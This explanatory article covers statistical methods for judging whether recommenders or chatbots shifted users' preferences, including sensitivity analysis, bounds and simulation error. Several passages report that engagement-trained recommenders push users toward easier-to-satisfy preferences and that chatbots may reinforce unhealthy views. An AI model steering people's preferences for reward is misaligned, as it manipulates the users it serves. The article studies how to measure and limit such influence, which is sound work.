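# Sensitivity analysis and bounds for judging whether an AI system shifted its users' preferences

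## The problem: judging a change in preferences that nobody observes

A recommender system decides which news stories, videos or products each user sees. Chatbots, which write replies to users, have a comparable influence over what people read. Both can change what their users want. Such a change is called a preference shift, defined as the difference between the preferences users have after using a system and those they would have had under a stated baseline, such as a feed of random items. Judging whether a system caused a shift usually relies on a statistical model of past use, which may be wrong. Analysts can use sensitivity analysis and bounds to account for this possibility. In a sensitivity analysis, they calculate how far a conclusion moves when an assumption behind it fails by a given amount. Bounds are the lowest and highest values of a quantity that are consistent with the data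 and the stated assumptions.

Recommenders are particularly suspect because of how companies train them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. If a company uses reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward) to maximise long-term engagement, the system earns more reward by moving users toward the easier preferences, even though nobody asked for that. Systems that optimise only the next click can shift users' preferences too. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice.

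### What the logs leave out

A news app records which stories it showed and which ones the user opened, but not what she wanted. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same gap in the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, privately assigns a value to each response, and labels the one she prefers. The values are unobservable, and the label covers only the pair she saw. Her choices are therefore evidence about her preferences only under an assumed rule that connects the two.

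The log also doesn't show what a user would now want if she had seen a different feed, which we would need to know to say that the ranking shifted her preferences. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, observes that every question about the effect of a treatment has this problem, because each person experiences only one of the treatments being compared. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, make the same point about judging a new decision rule from data that an older rule generated.

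The two gaps make each other worse. Suppose a user opens a sensational story on Monday and another on Tuesday. Perhaps she already liked such stories, or perhaps reading Monday's story made her want more of them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces the problem of telling these explanations apart to the economist James Heckman's work of 1981 and 1991. The standard remedy is a model in which each choice may depend on the one before and tastes may differ widely between people. Any distinction between the two explanations then depends partly on the data and partly on the form of the model.

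### Estimating a shift from slates and choices

Carroll and colleagues proposed a way to estimate a shift before a company deploys a new recommender, using only records that a real platform would have. At each step $t$, a user sees a list of items, the slate $s_t$, and picks one item $x_t$. The recommender's policy $\pi$ is the rule that determines the next slate from the history of slates and choices. The user's preferences $u_t$ and each item's features are lists of numbers. The value of an item to her is the product $u_t^T x_t$, which is large when the item's features align with her preferences. The platform's log records every $s_t$ and $x_t$ but does not record $u_t$.

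To get from choices to preferences they need a choice model, the assumed rule linking a person's current preferences to what she clicks. They use a version of the conditional logit, a standard rule in economics:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta x^T u_t}$$

The first factor is the share of the slate taken up by items of type $x$. The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the user follows her preferences; at zero, she picks at random from the slate. Under this rule, a user who opens sensational stories 60% of the time has a mild taste for them if they filled half the slate, and no taste either way if they filled 60% of it. The method assumes the rule is known. Carroll and colleagues call this almost a necessity, because the classical algorithm for learning both the rule and how preferences change requires linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size. They expect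 real users to meet neither condition.

With the choice model in hand they train a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Its input is a user's history of slates and choices up to step $t$. Its output is a belief about her preferences at the next step, meaning a probability for each preference she might have. Combining the belief with the choice model gives a predicted probability for each item on the next slate:

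$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Training compares this prediction with the item the user picked and adjusts the network to make such picks more probable. The training data never include the user's true preferences. The network implicitly learns a dynamics model, meaning a model of how a person's preferences change from one step to the next, given what the system shows.

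To predict the effect of a new policy $\pi'$, the researchers start from a user's real history and obtain a belief about her next preferences. They draw a slate from $\pi'$, draw a simulated choice from the predicted probabilities, and add both to the history as though they had happened. They repeat this up to the chosen horizon. The average over many runs estimates her future preferences under $\pi'$. They also simulate a recommender that picks at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. These stand in for how people would change with no recommender. Comparing the two sets of runs shows how far $\pi'$ would shift users' preferences away from that baseline.

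These runs begin with people whom the old system has already influenced, so they miss any harm it has already done. To estimate what a user would want had she met a different system from the start, Carroll and colleagues train another network to infer her initial preferences from her later behaviour, and start the simulation from those preferences. The network does not recover her initial beliefs, for example about what the feed would go on to offer, which may also have affected how her preferences developed.

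They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew because they had programmed them. After training on 10,000 histories of ten steps each, the model came close to an ideal calculation that used the true dynamics. The good result was partly due to the set-up. As they acknowledge, different beliefs about preferences can produce exactly the same choices. If half of all users would open a sensational story nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, the first round of clicks would look the same as if every user were indifferent and opened it half the time. In their experiments, the mathematical form they had imposed on the beliefs was enough to pick out good ones, but with real users nobody could check whether it had done so.

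The simulated recommenders also drew their slates at random, whereas commercial rankings are designed to depend on the user. Namkoong and colleagues note that even automated systems in technology firms act on features that are never logged.

### An invented news app

In an invented example, a news app has 10,000 users. For a month, half had heavy exposure to a new ranking and half saw a random feed. At the end of the month, 60% of the first group (3,000 people) and 40% of the second (2,000 people) prefer sensational news. We assume for now that the app measured these preferences without error. With the random feed as the baseline, the naive estimate of the shift is 20 percentage points.

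Users were not assigned to the two groups at random, though. Suppose some people have an appetite for conflict that the app does not record, and 80% of them prefer sensational news whichever feed they get, compared with 20% of everyone else. If this appetite also drew people to the new ranking, so that two thirds of the exposed group had it but only one third of the other group did, then 60% of the exposed group would prefer sensational news (two thirds of 80% plus one third of 20%), compared with 40% of the other group. These match the observed figures, even though the ranking in this example changed nobody's preferences.

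The error can also go the other way. If the ranking had mostly reached people with little taste for sensational news, and only 20% of them would have preferred it after a month of the random feed, the true shift in that group would be 40 points. The app's data are consistent with both possibilities. Manski notes that, in general, if a researcher believes people entered the groups as if by chance, and has no other information, no data can refute that belief.

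### Uncertainty that more data does not remove

The appetite for conflict is a hidden cause, which the literature calls an unobserved confounder. This is an unrecorded factor that affects both what the system showed a user and how her preferences developed. A factor must affect both to be a confounder. An unrecorded mood that changes people's preferences but doesn't affect which feed they get adds noise, and the comparison between the groups stays fair on average.

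Sampling error is a separate problem. With 5,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap is roughly 18 to 22 points, accounting for sampling error alone. With ten million users, the margin would fall below a tenth of a point either side, but it would be no clearer whether the ranking caused the gap. Manski separates the two problems by imagining a sample of unlimited size. Any uncertainty that would remain is a problem of identification, which larger samples of the same kind do not reduce.

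A quantity is point-identified if unlimited data would determine its value, and partially identified if unlimited data would only narrow it to a set of values. Suppose 100 of the app's users each open one story. Sixty saw a mixed list, and half of them chose a sensational story. The other 40 saw only sensational stories, so we can't infer their preferences from their choices. The share who prefer sensational news is therefore between 30% and 70%. If we also assume that the lists were unrelated to the users' tastes, the share is 50%. The bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower bounds are valid under the same data and assumptions.

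*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) contains a general version of this reasoning. The paper treats each type of preference as a supply of people and each observed pair of menu and choice as a demand, and lets people flow from a type to a pair only if that type would make that choice from that menu. Every allocation that balances supply and demand gives a possible distribution of preferences. The method yields sharp bounds even for menus that never appear in the data. It describes a distribution of preferences, so using it to measure a shift requires further assumptions about time.

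The sensitivity parameter is a middle ground between assuming no hidden cause and allowing any hidden cause. It is a number the analyst sets to limit how strong a hidden cause or a model error may be. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) presents sensitivity analysis this way, as partial identification with hidden causes allowed up to a specified strength. In the news app, the parameter could cap how many times more common the appetite for conflict is among exposed users than among unexposed users. At a cap of 1, the appetite is no more common among exposed users, and the estimate stays at 20 points. At a cap of 1.5, the true shift could be zero, because the appetite would produce the whole gap if it wholly determined preferences and 60% of exposed users and 40% of unexposed users had it.

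A platform can sometimes avoid much of this problem. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) starts from the fact that modern systems select and generate content partly by chance, so ordinary use amounts to many small experiments. If the platform logs two further elements of each interaction, analysts can estimate the causal effects of content features without a purpose-built trial. An outside assessor with an old log that lacks those elements cannot use this method.

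### Where the methods come from

Sensitivity analysis grew out of the dispute over smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer, complained in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* that further investigation had consisted very largely of repeating observations of the same kind, a complaint about identification. In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* that the excess risk among smokers was too large to arise from an indirect association. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical research, gives the relative risk in their argument as 9. If smoking did nothing, a hidden factor behind a ninefold risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, whereas 1.5 times is enough in the invented app. Namkoong and colleagues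 trace later work from Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin, who in 1983 modelled a hidden cause with limited influence on who receives a treatment, to Rosenbaum's influential 2002 version for a single yes-or-no decision. Manski derived bounds without limiting the hidden cause at all in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, a 1989 working paper that became an article in 1990. He later said such simple results arrived late partly because social scientists were fixated on single answers.

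Recommender researchers have since borrowed the sensitivity parameter for a different purpose, improving recommendations. *PUID* (2026) describes an earlier method, the Robust Deconfounder, that caps how far a hidden cause may alter a user's chance of seeing an item and trains a recommender to perform well in the worst case under that cap. The cap is the same for every user, although hidden causes probably matter more for users about whom the platform has recorded little. No published study appears to have put bounds on the preference shift that a recommender or chatbot caused in real users, so an assessor who wants such bounds has to adapt methods from medicine, economics and reinforcement learning.

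## Stating the claim: which shift, compared with what, in how many people

An assessor has to choose which quantity to bound before using any data. "The new ranking made people want sensational news" could be about how much the average user's preferences shifted or how many users' preferences shifted, and it has no definite meaning without a stated comparison. Different choices can reverse the verdict on the same system. To set aside the problem of hidden causes, suppose from here on that the news app assigned users to feeds at random, so that the groups were alike on average at the start.

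### A distance between two sets of preferences

Carroll and colleagues measure a shift by valuing a user's choices twice, once by the preferences she has now and once by the preferences she would have had under a baseline. They call the baseline preferences "safe", meaning only that they somewhat trust them not to be a problem. The distance is

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^T u_t^{\pi} - x_t^T u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

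As before, $x_t$ is the item she picks at step $t$, and its product with her preferences is its value to her. The first product uses $u_t^{\pi}$, her preferences under the policy $\pi$, and the second uses $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, the preferences she would have had at the same step under the baseline. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance in the slates and choices (and over the baseline preferences, if those are uncertain), and the sum runs over all steps. A large $D$ means she values the items she picks much more than she would have under the baseline.

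Suppose two numbers describe each story in the news app, one for sensational and one for local news. After a month on the new ranking, a user's preferences are (0.8, 0.2), and on a random feed they would have been (0.3, 0.7). When she opens a sensational story, (1, 0), the term is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. When she opens a local story, (0, 1), the term is 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If 60% of the stories she opens are sensational, the expected term is 0.1 per step. If half are sensational, the expected term is zero, although her preferences have shifted by the same amount.

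$D$ counts a change of taste only in proportion to what the user goes on to pick, so losing all interest in gardening columns adds nothing if she no longer opens them. $D$ can also be negative. For both reasons, it is not a distance in the geometric sense. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, one recommender, trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, earned a total value of 5.28 by the simulated users' actual preferences, 6.21 by their initial preferences and 4.57 by the preferences they would have had on a random feed. $D$ was therefore −0.93 against the initial preferences and 0.71 against the random feed. The sign depends on the baseline, and the standard errors (below 0.1 for each average) are too small to explain the difference. For the recommender trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty, the two values of $D$ were 7.57 and 8.58, which would have been a warning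 with either baseline.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose half of the news app's users preferred sensational news at the start of the month. By the end, 60% of users on the new ranking did, compared with 40% of those on the random feed and 65% of a third group that stayed on the previous ranking. It is therefore correct to say that the new ranking raised the share by 10 points relative to users' initial preferences, raised it by 20 points relative to the random feed, and lowered it by 5 points relative to the previous ranking.

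Initial preferences are the simplest baseline, because they require no guess about how people would otherwise have developed. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the app. If an election fell in that month, the 10 points include its effect. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline "very crude" and warn that optimising for it alone would produce a system that keeps users' preferences static. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a therapy chatbot. A chatbot trained to satisfy what a client endorses at the outset may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorsed then but would otherwise have come to question.

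Comparing against a random feed accounts for the election, which affects people on both feeds. Carroll and colleagues (2022) ideally wanted to compare against a user who could see and process all content, rather than a small, biased slate. No such user exists, so they used random slates, which the recommender doesn't control. But a random feed has effects of its own. In their simulation, it moved users towards the opposite region of preferences from the one into which the trained recommenders pushed them. In the invented app, the random feed is associated with a 10-point fall. That may be how people would have changed anyway, or it may be the result of a month of badly chosen stories, and we can't tell which from this comparison. A random feed also reflects the make-up of the catalogue, so if 70% of the app's stories are sensational, about 70% of the stories in the "natural" baseline will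 be too.

The previous system is the obvious comparison for a company deciding whether to launch a new one, because both feeds are real products and the data usually exist. But the old ranking has already influenced everybody. If each of ten successive rankings raises the share by two points, every launch looks harmless even though the share rises by 20 points in total.

One could also compare the system with one that always does nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence this way, saying that a policy influences a person if her preferences develop differently under it than under such an "inaction policy". This baseline seems to suit chatbots better than a random one, since a chatbot that gave random replies would be unlike anything people use. It is still unclear what counts as doing nothing, though, because people without the chatbot would put their questions to a search engine,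 a friend, or nobody. Carroll, Foote and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice and argue that the harder it is, the more cautious developers should be.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. For deciding whether to launch the new ranking, the relevant comparison is with the previous system. Finding out whether the app has changed its users requires a comparison with the random feed or with no app, since a small difference from the previous system doesn't show that the app has left them unchanged.

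### When the baseline moves: Facebook in 2020

Another problem with the previous system is that it may change during the study. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook's news feed, published in *Science* in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election, some consenting users had a reverse-chronological feed while a control group kept the personalised one. One hypothesis listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* was that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation over political issues.

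UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms in 2020 election* (2023) reports that the chronological feed showed people more content from moderate friends and from sources with ideologically mixed audiences. It also reduced uncivil content and increased political content and content from untrustworthy sources. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, reported that three months of altered feeds did not notably affect people's attitudes.

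The finding about untrustworthy content may not show that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from it, because the control group did not have that algorithm for the whole period. After the election, the company made temporary emergency changes to limit misinformation about voter fraud. The letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* reports that these changes systematically reduced the misinformation in the control group's feeds, and argues that readers may therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the algorithm. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*, dates the letter to 26 September 2024, more than a year after the original study. Who knew about the changes is disputed. According to Courthouse News, the study's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced them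 publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta, Facebook's owner, said that it had been forthcoming.

As a hypothetical example, if untrustworthy sources supplied 5% of the ordinary feed, 4% of the chronological feed and 3% of the emergency feed, the personalised algorithm would look better than the chronological one during the emergency and worse in any other month. The lottery would still give a fair comparison of the feeds that people had, but it would be a mistake to call the emergency feed "the algorithm". An assessor who uses a previous system as the baseline therefore needs a dated record of every change to it. The result about attitudes is limited in the same way, because it covers three months and a comparison with the feed that Facebook happened to run that autumn.

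### Why a shift is not yet manipulation

Even with a sound measure and a fixed baseline, a shift may be harmless. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) criticises an earlier definition of manipulation as "any significant change in preference", and notes that showing a shift to be harmful inevitably involves a value-laden debate. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) make a similar objection to the random-feed baseline, since some people welcome the change a recommender causes. One of them dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gave him the taste would cause a shift relative to any sensible baseline, and he would be grateful for it.

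In an example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, complete knowledge of a person's preferences does not settle what an AI system should do. At each step the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob wants it never to show him such content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Exposure turns him into one, and he then wants the system always to show it, even if he were to stop believing. The natural Bob scores the first exposure −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one +100. If the designers add up the scores Bob gives at each step, the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to show him conspiracy theories every time. If they use the natural Bob's scores throughout, the best policy is to do nothing.

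The general definition goes as follows. Let $\theta$ stand for a person's state of mind and $r_\theta(t)$ for the score that she gives, in that state, to what the system does at step $t$ and to the outcome. The value of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps, as judged from $\theta$, is the expected total of those scores:

$$V_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(1) + r_\theta(2) + \dots + r_\theta(H) \;\middle|\; \pi \,\right]$$

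A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximises $V_\theta$ for every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because no policy is best for both of his states of mind.

The intuition that the natural Bob is the right judge comes from the story, according to the paper, and another story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Suppose the system signs Bob up for a choir, which he dreads beforehand and loves afterwards. In both stories the converted Bob values what he gets at 100 per step and the Bob of the inaction baseline would have valued it at −100, so the gap on a measure like $D$ is 200 per step. An assessor could estimate that gap perfectly and still not know whether to object to the influence.

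As a cautious rule, the designers could accept a policy only if every possible version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. In the conspiracy example only inaction passes, which is reassuring, but the same rule must also keep Bob out of the choir. The paper compares eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and finds that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

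Ashton and Franklin would settle such cases by learning people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, which they consider more stable. They suggest that a system could ask for consent before recommending something likely to change a user, much as film classification warns viewers in advance, but they admit that a recommender might change the meta-preferences first. It is therefore better for an assessor to ask users whether they would welcome the change before they see the new feed. A survey at the end of the month is weak evidence that they welcome it, because the converted Bob would approve of his conversion.

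Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, take a more mechanical approach and test recommendation algorithms on simulated users. A user's initial preference for an item is the probability that she clicks on it when it is the only item on the list and she has seen no earlier recommendations. The items with the highest probabilities are her favourites. For a ranked list $L$, let $C_L$ be the average click probability and $F_L$ the share of expected clicks that go to favourites. The reference $U$ is a list ranked by her initial preferences. The manipulation score is

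$$\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U - F_L}{F_U + F_L},\, 0\right\} + \max\left\{\frac{C_L - C_U}{C_U + C_L},\, 0\right\}\right)$$

The manipulation score equals 1 when the list neither draws more clicks than the reference nor sends a smaller share of them to favourites, and it is at most $e^2$, about 7.4. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller prefers a fast, expensive option to a slow, cheap one and to a decoy that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one. With her favourite at the top, the average click probability is 25.6% and half the clicks go to the favourite. With the cheap option and its decoy at the top, the click probability rises to 26.4% and the favourite's share falls to 24%. With the first list as the reference, the second scores about 1.44. Her underlying tastes are the same in both cases, so a high score does not require any lasting shift.

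For longer interactions they use a separate metric, also called preference shift. It compares the user's ranked favourites before the first round, $\mathcal{L}_0$, with those after round $r$, $\mathcal{L}_r$:

$$PS_r = 1 - (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}\, \frac{|\mathcal{L}_{0,:d} \cap \mathcal{L}_{r,:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of the top $d$ items that the two lists have in common, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top of the lists. With $p = 0.5$, swapping a user's first and second favourites gives a shift of 0.5, and swapping her second and third gives 0.125. The metric detects a loss of interest in gardening columns, which $D$ would miss. But it measures change from the user's initial preferences, so on real people it would also count ordinary drift.

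In these simulations, the algorithms with better click rates also manipulated more, and algorithms that took recent behaviour into account caused larger shifts. How much this shows depends on how manipulation is defined. A later version of *Understanding or Manipulation* counts a user as manipulated if her preferences changed during the interaction and the change increased the platform's revenue, whatever anyone intended. That definition covers a recipe app that gives its users a welcome taste for mushrooms and sells more cookbooks as a result. It would not cover an app that makes people miserable but earns nothing from it. The metrics look useful for deciding which systems to examine more closely, but they aren't enough to justify the word "manipulation", particularly since the EU's AI Act makes some manipulation illegal, as Ashton and Franklin note.

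### How many people changed

The 20-point shift in the news app is a difference between two groups, and $D$ is also an average. We can't determine from either one exactly how many people the ranking changed, even if a perfect lottery assigned the feeds, because each person sees only one feed.

To see what the trial does establish, we can sort users into four types by what they would prefer after a month on each feed. The types have unknown shares $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

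| Would prefer sensational news | Share | If the ranking pushed as few people as possible | If it pushed as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| on either feed | $a$ | 40% | 0% |
| only on the new ranking | $b$ | 20% | 60% |
| only on the random feed | $c$ | 0% | 40% |
| on neither | $d$ | 40% | 0% |

The ranking pushed the people in $b$ towards sensational news and the people in $c$ away from it. On the new ranking, types $a$ and $b$ prefer sensational news, so $a + b = 60\%$. On the random feed, types $a$ and $c$ do, so $a + c = 40\%$. Subtracting gives $b - c = 20\%$, which is the average shift, and this is all that the trial determines about the two shares. Since $b = 60\% - a$, everything depends on $a$. It cannot exceed 40%, because everyone in $a$ is among the 40% who would prefer sensational news on the random feed, so $b$ is at least 20%. It can be as low as zero, because 60% and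 40% just fit into the population without overlapping, so $b$ can reach 60%. Any value in between is possible too, which makes the bounds sharp. Statisticians call them Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. With $p_1$ for the share on the new ranking and $p_0$ for the share on the random feed, they are

$$\max(0,\ p_1 - p_0) \le b \le \min(p_1,\ 1 - p_0)$$

The new ranking therefore pushed between 1,000 and 3,000 of its 5,000 users towards sensational news. If it pushed 3,000 towards it, it also pushed the other 2,000 away, so it changed everyone's preference. If half of each group had ended up preferring sensational news, the average effect would have been zero, but the ranking might have changed nobody, or it might have given every user the opposite preference to the one they would otherwise have had. The finding that Facebook's altered feeds did not notably affect attitudes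 is open to the same doubt if, as is usual in such trials, it rests on group averages.

If we assume that the ranking never puts anyone off sensational news, $c$ is zero and $b$ is exactly 20%. But some people do tire of sensational news when they see a lot of it, and the trial cannot rule this out. Measuring preferences before the trial is a better way to narrow the range. Suppose that among the half of users who already preferred sensational news, 90% still do after a month on the new ranking and 70% after a month on the random feed. Among the other half, the figures are 30% and 10%. The overall shares are 60% and 40%, as before. Applying the bounds to each half separately gives a range of 20% to 30% in both, and therefore overall. Asking users one question before the month began would have lowered the upper limit from 60% to 30%.

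## How errors in the learned model change the verdict

A trial can measure a shift only after some users have used the new system for a while, so an assessor who wants a verdict before launch has to estimate the shift with a learned dynamics model. The size of the model's errors is normally unknown, but Carroll and colleagues used simulated users, so they could score each recommender once with the true preferences and once with the learned model's estimates.

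### The same recommenders scored twice

In this simulation, preferences and items are points on a circle. A user values an item most when the two coincide and least when they lie on opposite sides. All users start near 130°. After each slate, a user forms an expectation about future slates and tends to adopt preferences that the expected feed would satisfy better, although her current preferences carry nine times the weight of the new ones. Her choices are most consistent near 270°, so a recommender can get the most engagement there, with a smaller peak at 80°. On a random feed, users mostly drift towards 80°, but a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drives them to 270°.

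Carroll and colleagues trained the learned model on 7,500 of the 10,000 histories and checked its predictions on the other 2,500. Then they trained recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. They trained one version of each on the true users and another on users simulated by the learned model, which is more realistic for a company that doesn't want to experiment on the public. They scored all four recommenders over 1,000 histories.

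The table below gives $D$ relative to the random feed. The first number in each cell uses users' current preferences to value the items they picked, and the second uses their random-feed preferences. Carroll and colleagues report these values separately, and the differences are calculated from their results.

| Recommender | Trained on | $D$ by true preferences | $D$ by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
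| No penalty | true users | 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58 | 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53 |
| No penalty | learned model | 6.40 − (−1.83) = 8.23 | 6.49 − 1.48 = 5.01 |
| Penalty | true users | 5.28 − 4.57 = 0.71 | 5.42 − 3.88 = 1.54 |
| Penalty | learned model | 5.48 − 4.43 = 1.05 | 5.78 − 4.41 = 1.37 |

By either calculation, both unpenalised recommenders shift preferences more than both penalised ones, so an assessor who only had to choose between the two kinds would choose correctly. Carroll and colleagues stress that the ranking stayed the same. But the learned model underestimated the largest shift by more than half, and its figure of 3.53 is slightly below the true figure for a recommender that pursued only the next click (5.71 − 2.01 = 3.70). Among the recommenders trained on true users, the unpenalised one truly shifts preferences about twelve times as much as the penalised one, but only about twice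 as much according to the learned model.

The order within each pair also flips between the true and estimated shifts. Without a penalty, for example, the recommender trained on true users has the larger true shift but the smaller estimated one. The true gaps within the pairs are only about 0.35 and may be partly noise, since the standard error on each average is up to 0.1. The estimated shifts of the two unpenalised recommenders differ by 1.48, which is too much to be noise.

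Whether these errors change the verdict depends on the rule used to reach it. Suppose a company stops any launch for which $D$ exceeds 4. The recommender with a true shift of 8.58 would pass, because its estimate is 3.53. With a limit of 1, the penalised recommender with a true shift of 0.71 would fail, because its estimate is 1.54.

Most of the error is in the baseline, the estimate of users' preferences on a random feed. For the unpenalised recommender trained on true users, the learned model's figure for current preferences is 1.91 too low and its figure for random-feed preferences is 3.14 too high. For the recommender trained on the learned model, the current figure is right to within 0.09 and the random-feed figure is 3.31 too high. One likely reason is that the method infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices. If the recommender has already drawn her towards 270°, those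 choices make it look as though she had always liked what she finds there, and the estimate of her random-feed preferences starts from the wrong place. The learned model's figures for initial preferences are also too high for both recommenders, which fits this explanation. A shortage of random-feed data is unlikely to be the reason, since half of the logged histories came from a policy that showed the random feed 80% of the time. In a separate test, Carroll and colleagues found that estimates of preferences under a different feed were generally somewhat worse than their other estimates, which they attributed to the approximate starting point and the change of policy.

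### Histories that the logs do not contain

A new recommender produces sequences of slates that the old one never showed. In half of the simulated logs, each slate was drawn at random from types centred on 36 points around the circle. The chance that ten slates in a row are all centred within 30° of 270° is less than one in ten million, so a model trained on these logs has to extrapolate if a recommender keeps showing the same kind of slate. Carroll and colleagues are hopeful about real platforms because the platforms' logs usually come from many different policies.

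Some evidence for this comes from real users. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, studied the screen where new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. They trained a user model on logs from an old policy for choosing which artists to show, then ran 200,000 simulated users through a new policy. The simulation predicted 1.36% more selections and 1.02% fewer artists viewed. After the launch, a sample of 500,000 real users made 1.17% more selections and viewed 0.78% fewer artists. The predictions agree well with these results, although the 95% intervals for both selection figures include zero.

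Hsu and colleagues attribute this to varied training data and a new policy that was not radically different from the old one. A recommender that changes what people want is likely to break the second condition, because it will lead users into states that the old system seldom produced. Choosing artists on a sign-up screen also takes only one session, which leaves little time for tastes to change.

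### How small errors grow

To simulate a month of use, an assessor feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. Let $z_k$ be a user's true state after $k$ steps and $\hat{z}_k$ the simulated one. Suppose the model is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$ in a single step, and the true dynamics multiply the gap between any two states by at most $L$ per step. The error after the next step is at most the new one-step error plus the old error multiplied by $L$. Starting from no error, this gives the bound proved in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026):

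$$\|\hat{z}_k - z_k\| \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

Suppose a taste for sensational news runs from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. If differences between users shrink over time, with $L = 0.8$, the error never exceeds 0.05. If they stay the same size, with $L = 1$, the error could reach 0.10 after ten steps and 0.30 after thirty. If they widen, with $L = 1.2$, the error could reach 0.26 after ten steps, and after thirty the bound is 11.8, which is useless because it exceeds the whole scale. The true error may be well below the bound. But the proof assumes that the real and simulated users see the same sequence of slates, and a personalised recommender would soon show them different ones.

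In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of learned models on simulated physical tasks, one model's error was relatively low over short runs but grew exponentially over long ones. In a task where a spinning object comes to rest, however, errors fell over time, because the final state is easy to predict. People whose preferences settle may also be easy to predict, as long as the model is right about where they settle. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, preferences could settle at either of two points, and a small early error could send a simulated user to the wrong one.

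Simulated conversations have a similar problem. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) tested six language models on how people revise a belief after reading peers' messages. The results were mixed, and over several rounds the simulated beliefs drifted away from the human ones, even when they started from real human beliefs. The paper warns that a simulation may drift into conditions where the models no longer reproduce human updates faithfully.

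Researchers often keep simulations short to limit the growth of errors. This helps little with preference shifts, which may take months to develop. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that what happens beyond the horizon of reliable prediction still matters for the decision.

### Beliefs that predict the same choices

A model that predicts every choice as well as possible may still infer the wrong preferences, because users with opposite strong tastes and users who are all indifferent can produce the same pattern of clicks in a single round.

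Repeated choices by the same people could show whether users have strong opposing tastes or are all indifferent. If half of the users open a sensational story nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten, a user would make the same choice twice in a row 82% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent. This works only if her tastes stay the same between the two choices. If they change at every step, we see only one choice for each state of her preferences and cannot tell the two explanations apart.

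In the simulation, the learned model assumed that each belief is a mixture of four bell-shaped humps on the circle. This assumption helped because the users' true initial preferences formed one such hump.

### Simulated users and real ones

The shortfall of more than half comes from one simulation, and it could be larger or smaller for real people. Preferences in that simulation have only one dimension, a position on the circle. A user who likes both gardening and politics has to sit halfway between them, where she would most like a mixture of the two. She can exchange one taste for another, but she can't lose interest in everything. Users must also pick something from every slate, and they are all equally open to change. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The large shifts therefore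 show what the method can detect, not how often such shifts occur.

Real preferences also change for reasons unrelated to a feed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists age, the passage of time, a person's physical state and surroundings, and her own choices, which matter most when her preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. A model trained on logs that record none of these may attribute the changes to the slates. Carroll and colleagues expect real users' preferences to depend on their beliefs about the world as well, and think that capturing this might take far more, and more varied, data.

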